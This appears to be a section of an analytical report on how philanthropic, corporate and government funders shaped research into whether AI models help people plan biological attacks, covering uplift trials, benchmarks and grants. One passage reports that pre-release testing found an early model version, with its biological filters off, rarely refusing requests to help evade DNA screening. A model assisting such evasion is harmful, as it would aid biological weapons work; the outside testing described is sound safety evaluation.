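American government bodies have investigated different questions. Los Alamos tested unskilled people in a laboratory, and the Defense Department commissioned the National Academies to study what AI tools could help design. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to test leading models for national security risks, including biological ones.

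Officials also want AI for their own defensive work. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026), OpenAI offered vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology. The British lab takes a similar approach and will get access to models through the same programme.

There is too little public information to tell which attackers CAISI worries about most. The Los Alamos pilot is better evidence of how a government body chooses to spend its own research money, but one trial with ten people is weak evidence of the priorities of the US government as a whole.

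### OpenAI's trial with experts

OpenAI ran one of the first controlled trials of a chatbot's effect on planning a biological attack. It published the results in January 2024, the same month that RAND published its full study. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. Graders scored their answers to questions about the stages of an attack.

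On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with access to GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each arm, the trial could have missed a modest effect. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, which may explain the experts' larger gain.

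The focus on novices was not inevitable, since a company that did not need grants had studied trained biologists before the large novice trials began. Later trials could have followed up on the larger gain among experts, but most studied people with little or no training.

OpenAI has since added tests that bear more on whether AI could help a skilled team, or partly replace one, and have little to do with novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests from November 2026. In the first, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The second measures whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology, and the third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out on its own.

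### Grants and programmes from the companies

In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants for a round of grants. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which will study how experts and AI developers can share information about biological threats from AI across borders and between laboratories. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that OpenAI committed $1 million in total and that NTI's share is not public. An equal split would give each recipient:

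$1,000,000 ÷ 14 ≈ $71,000

Each recipient can also get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, so the credits could be worth far more than the cash.

NTI's Hayley Severance told the magazine she worried about sophisticated actors becoming able to do "even more sophisticated" things, which is close to Lentzos's concern about states and well-resourced groups. But NTI was an early Open Philanthropy grantee and applied to OpenAI with its own project. OpenAI's grant therefore shows that a second funder found NTI's idea worthwhile, and is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have thought of it on its own.

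According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs began a programme in July 2026 to stop misuse of DeepMind's models and to help governments and scientists prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. DeepMind says it has more than 15 partnerships of this kind.

### Reflection's comparison with a rival

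Reflection AI was about to release Beam as an open model that anyone could download, so it asked the narrower question of whether Beam would add to the danger from open models that people could already get. It therefore compared Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, and did not include an internet-only group in its novice trial.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the results for 20 people without science degrees, ten for each model:

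| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person with Kimi scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been:

(66 − 56) ÷ 9 = 1.1

The trial therefore gives hardly any information about which model is more helpful.

Comparison with existing models is reasonable for a company deciding on one release, but it can miss a gradual increase. If each new open model gave an attacker 10% more help than the last, no trial with 20 people would detect the step. After ten releases the help would have grown by a factor of about 2.6:

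1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A comparison with the internet alone would be more likely to reveal the accumulated change.

Reflection was unusually open about why it studied novices. It chose the attacker and the virus to give "the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". Its choice therefore depended on what officials, researchers and customers would accept, and the earlier research had partly shaped their expectations.

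### Hewlett's question about benchmarks

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation mostly supports work in fields such as education, the environment and the arts. On 12 September 2026, it awarded the University of Virginia a $3.4 million grant, the clearest case of a funder from outside the field questioning how the field measures risk. Stephen Turner, who leads the project, told the UVA School of Data Science that companies, governments and funders base their decisions about AI and biological risk largely on benchmark scores. He wants to know how well those scores predict what a person can do with a model.

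His team plans to recruit about 150 upper-level undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related fields. It will randomly assign them either a leading AI model or web search to use in writing or correcting laboratory protocols. Staff at Signature Science, a company that does biodefence work for the US government, will score each protocol and then try to carry it out without knowing which group wrote it. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard laboratory cells.

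The Virginia trial is designed to separate the quality of the advice from laboratory skill. The Boston trial tested both together, and Rodriguez and colleagues had to separate their effects afterwards. In the Virginia trial, professionals will do the laboratory work, so a failure will more often mean that the protocol was bad. But a success won't show whether the student who wrote the protocol could have carried it out.

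The participants also know more biology than most people in the earlier trials. If Chan and colleagues are right that such people gain more from chatbots than novices do, this trial may detect an effect that the Boston trial missed.

The trial will still be fairly small. If 30% of the protocols written with a web search work, a trial with 75 people in each group, each writing one protocol, would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 52%. It would often miss a smaller improvement. Asking each person for several protocols would help.

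The university describes a comparison between "a frontier AI model" and a web search. With only one model, the study could reveal a gap between the model's benchmark score and what people achieved with it, but it could not answer the central question of whether higher scores generally bring more help. That would require models with a range of scores, and dividing 75 people among three models would leave only 25 for each.

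Part of the grant funds separate work by two of Turner's colleagues, who will test whether they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping it useful. Policy specialists at the university will connect the results to current debates.

Hewlett's question challenges the premise, behind many earlier grants, that test scores predict what people can do. Open Philanthropy paid for LAB-Bench and supported SecureBio, whose tests companies now cite when they decide on safeguards. If the scores predict little, some of that money bought a poor measure of danger. Earlier funders had already begun to check this before Hewlett's grant, which will test it more directly. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the Boston trial, along with the companies' Forum and the Packard Foundation.

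### What passed from the first grantees to the new payers

Agreement between payers is much better evidence when they judge separately. Assume that a payer would fund a question 80% of the time if it is important and 20% of the time if it isn't. Three separate payers who all fund it make importance more likely by a factor of:

(0.8 ÷ 0.2)³ = 64

If the three funders judged independently, someone who started at even odds should end up about 98% confident that the question is important. If all three followed the same adviser, they supply only one judgement, which multiplies the odds by 4 and should raise confidence only to 80%. The actual funders fall somewhere between these extremes.

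Test materials are the strongest link. Reflection ran seven automated tests of Beam's biological abilities and refusals, and SecureBio had either built each test or supplied its human expert scores. Participants in Reflection's novice trial also worked on the same virus that researchers close to SecureBio had used in the 2023 study of the altered Llama. Reflection may not have copied that study, as it said it chose the virus because it is dangerous and scientists have already described its reconstruction.

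OpenAI relies on SecureBio as well, and the results can change its products. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The episode is a good argument for outside testing, but it also means that an organisation supported by Coefficient Giving helps decide what counts as dangerous behaviour. The same SecureBio team takes grants from the companies' Forum, so both philanthropic and industry funders influence its tests.

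SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have also advised the US government. In 2024 NIST asked for comments on how to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists its reply, by Jeyapragasan, Gopal and Esvelt. Gopal and Esvelt had worked on the 2023 chatbot studies. The Johns Hopkins center later advised CAISI on which biological tests to build. Its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends ranking biological risks by their outcomes first and designing tests for the worst, and warns against a "focus on lower-consequence risks". Open Philanthropy had adopted a similar criterion before its first grant to the center. Neither document shows that officials took the advice.

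Staff have also moved into government from philanthropic grantees, though many came from companies. The AI Security Institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI and before that at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Her career alone is weak evidence of how the institute chose its biological tests.

Hewlett's grantee, Turner, is the most independent of the new researchers. He says he has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, much of it at Signature Science doing work for the US government (Turner 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*). He announced a review of the gap between benchmark scores and real danger a week before the date of the grant, so the idea didn't come from the award. But he had to learn the subject from the existing literature. He names 20 groups whose work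 he drew on or who fund it, and at least eight had received money from Open Philanthropy or funders with a similar outlook. A ninth, Sentinel Bio, is one of those funders.

The definition of uplift passed in the other direction. In 2023 the first grantees left out a comparison group with only internet access, while OpenAI, RAND and later researchers included one. Trials of new drugs and teaching methods normally have a comparison group, so the new funders didn't need to get the idea from effective altruism.

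### Whether the question is simply the natural one

A defender of the funders can say that they converged on the same question because it is obvious. A company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, most of them with no training in biology, will wonder what its most malicious users could do with it. A government responsible for public safety will wonder the same. People also feared amateur attackers before Open Philanthropy started its biosecurity programme.

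The new funders' differing choices suggest that grantees did not simply pass on the views of their original funder. If they had, the new funders would probably have shared more of the original funder's priorities. Instead, Britain chose detection and medicines, OpenAI funded NTI's work on information sharing, and Hewlett questioned the tests. The Los Alamos pilot is especially good evidence because the laboratory paid for it.

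But a question can be natural to ask and still become a top priority because of who worked on it first. DeepSeek and Alibaba are well outside the American and British circle of grantees, and Ho and Berg knew of no published biological tests by either company in mid-2025. If the question were as obvious as defenders suggest, the two companies would probably have published some results. Commercial caution or secret testing could also explain the lack of published results, so this is only weak evidence against the defenders.

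Most plausibly, the danger was obvious enough to attract independent funders, and the early grantees had much more influence over how people measure it than over whether others funded work on it. Reflection would probably have tested its model for biological risk without SecureBio, because it needed to justify an open release. But it would have had to find other tests, and might have assumed a different kind of attacker.

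The new funders have not published a trial of how much AI would help a state programme either. If Coefficient Giving's beliefs about the far future were the only reason for the lack of published trials, funders without those beliefs should have begun to publish some. They have had less time and may be working in secret, but the practical obstacles to such trials affect every funder.
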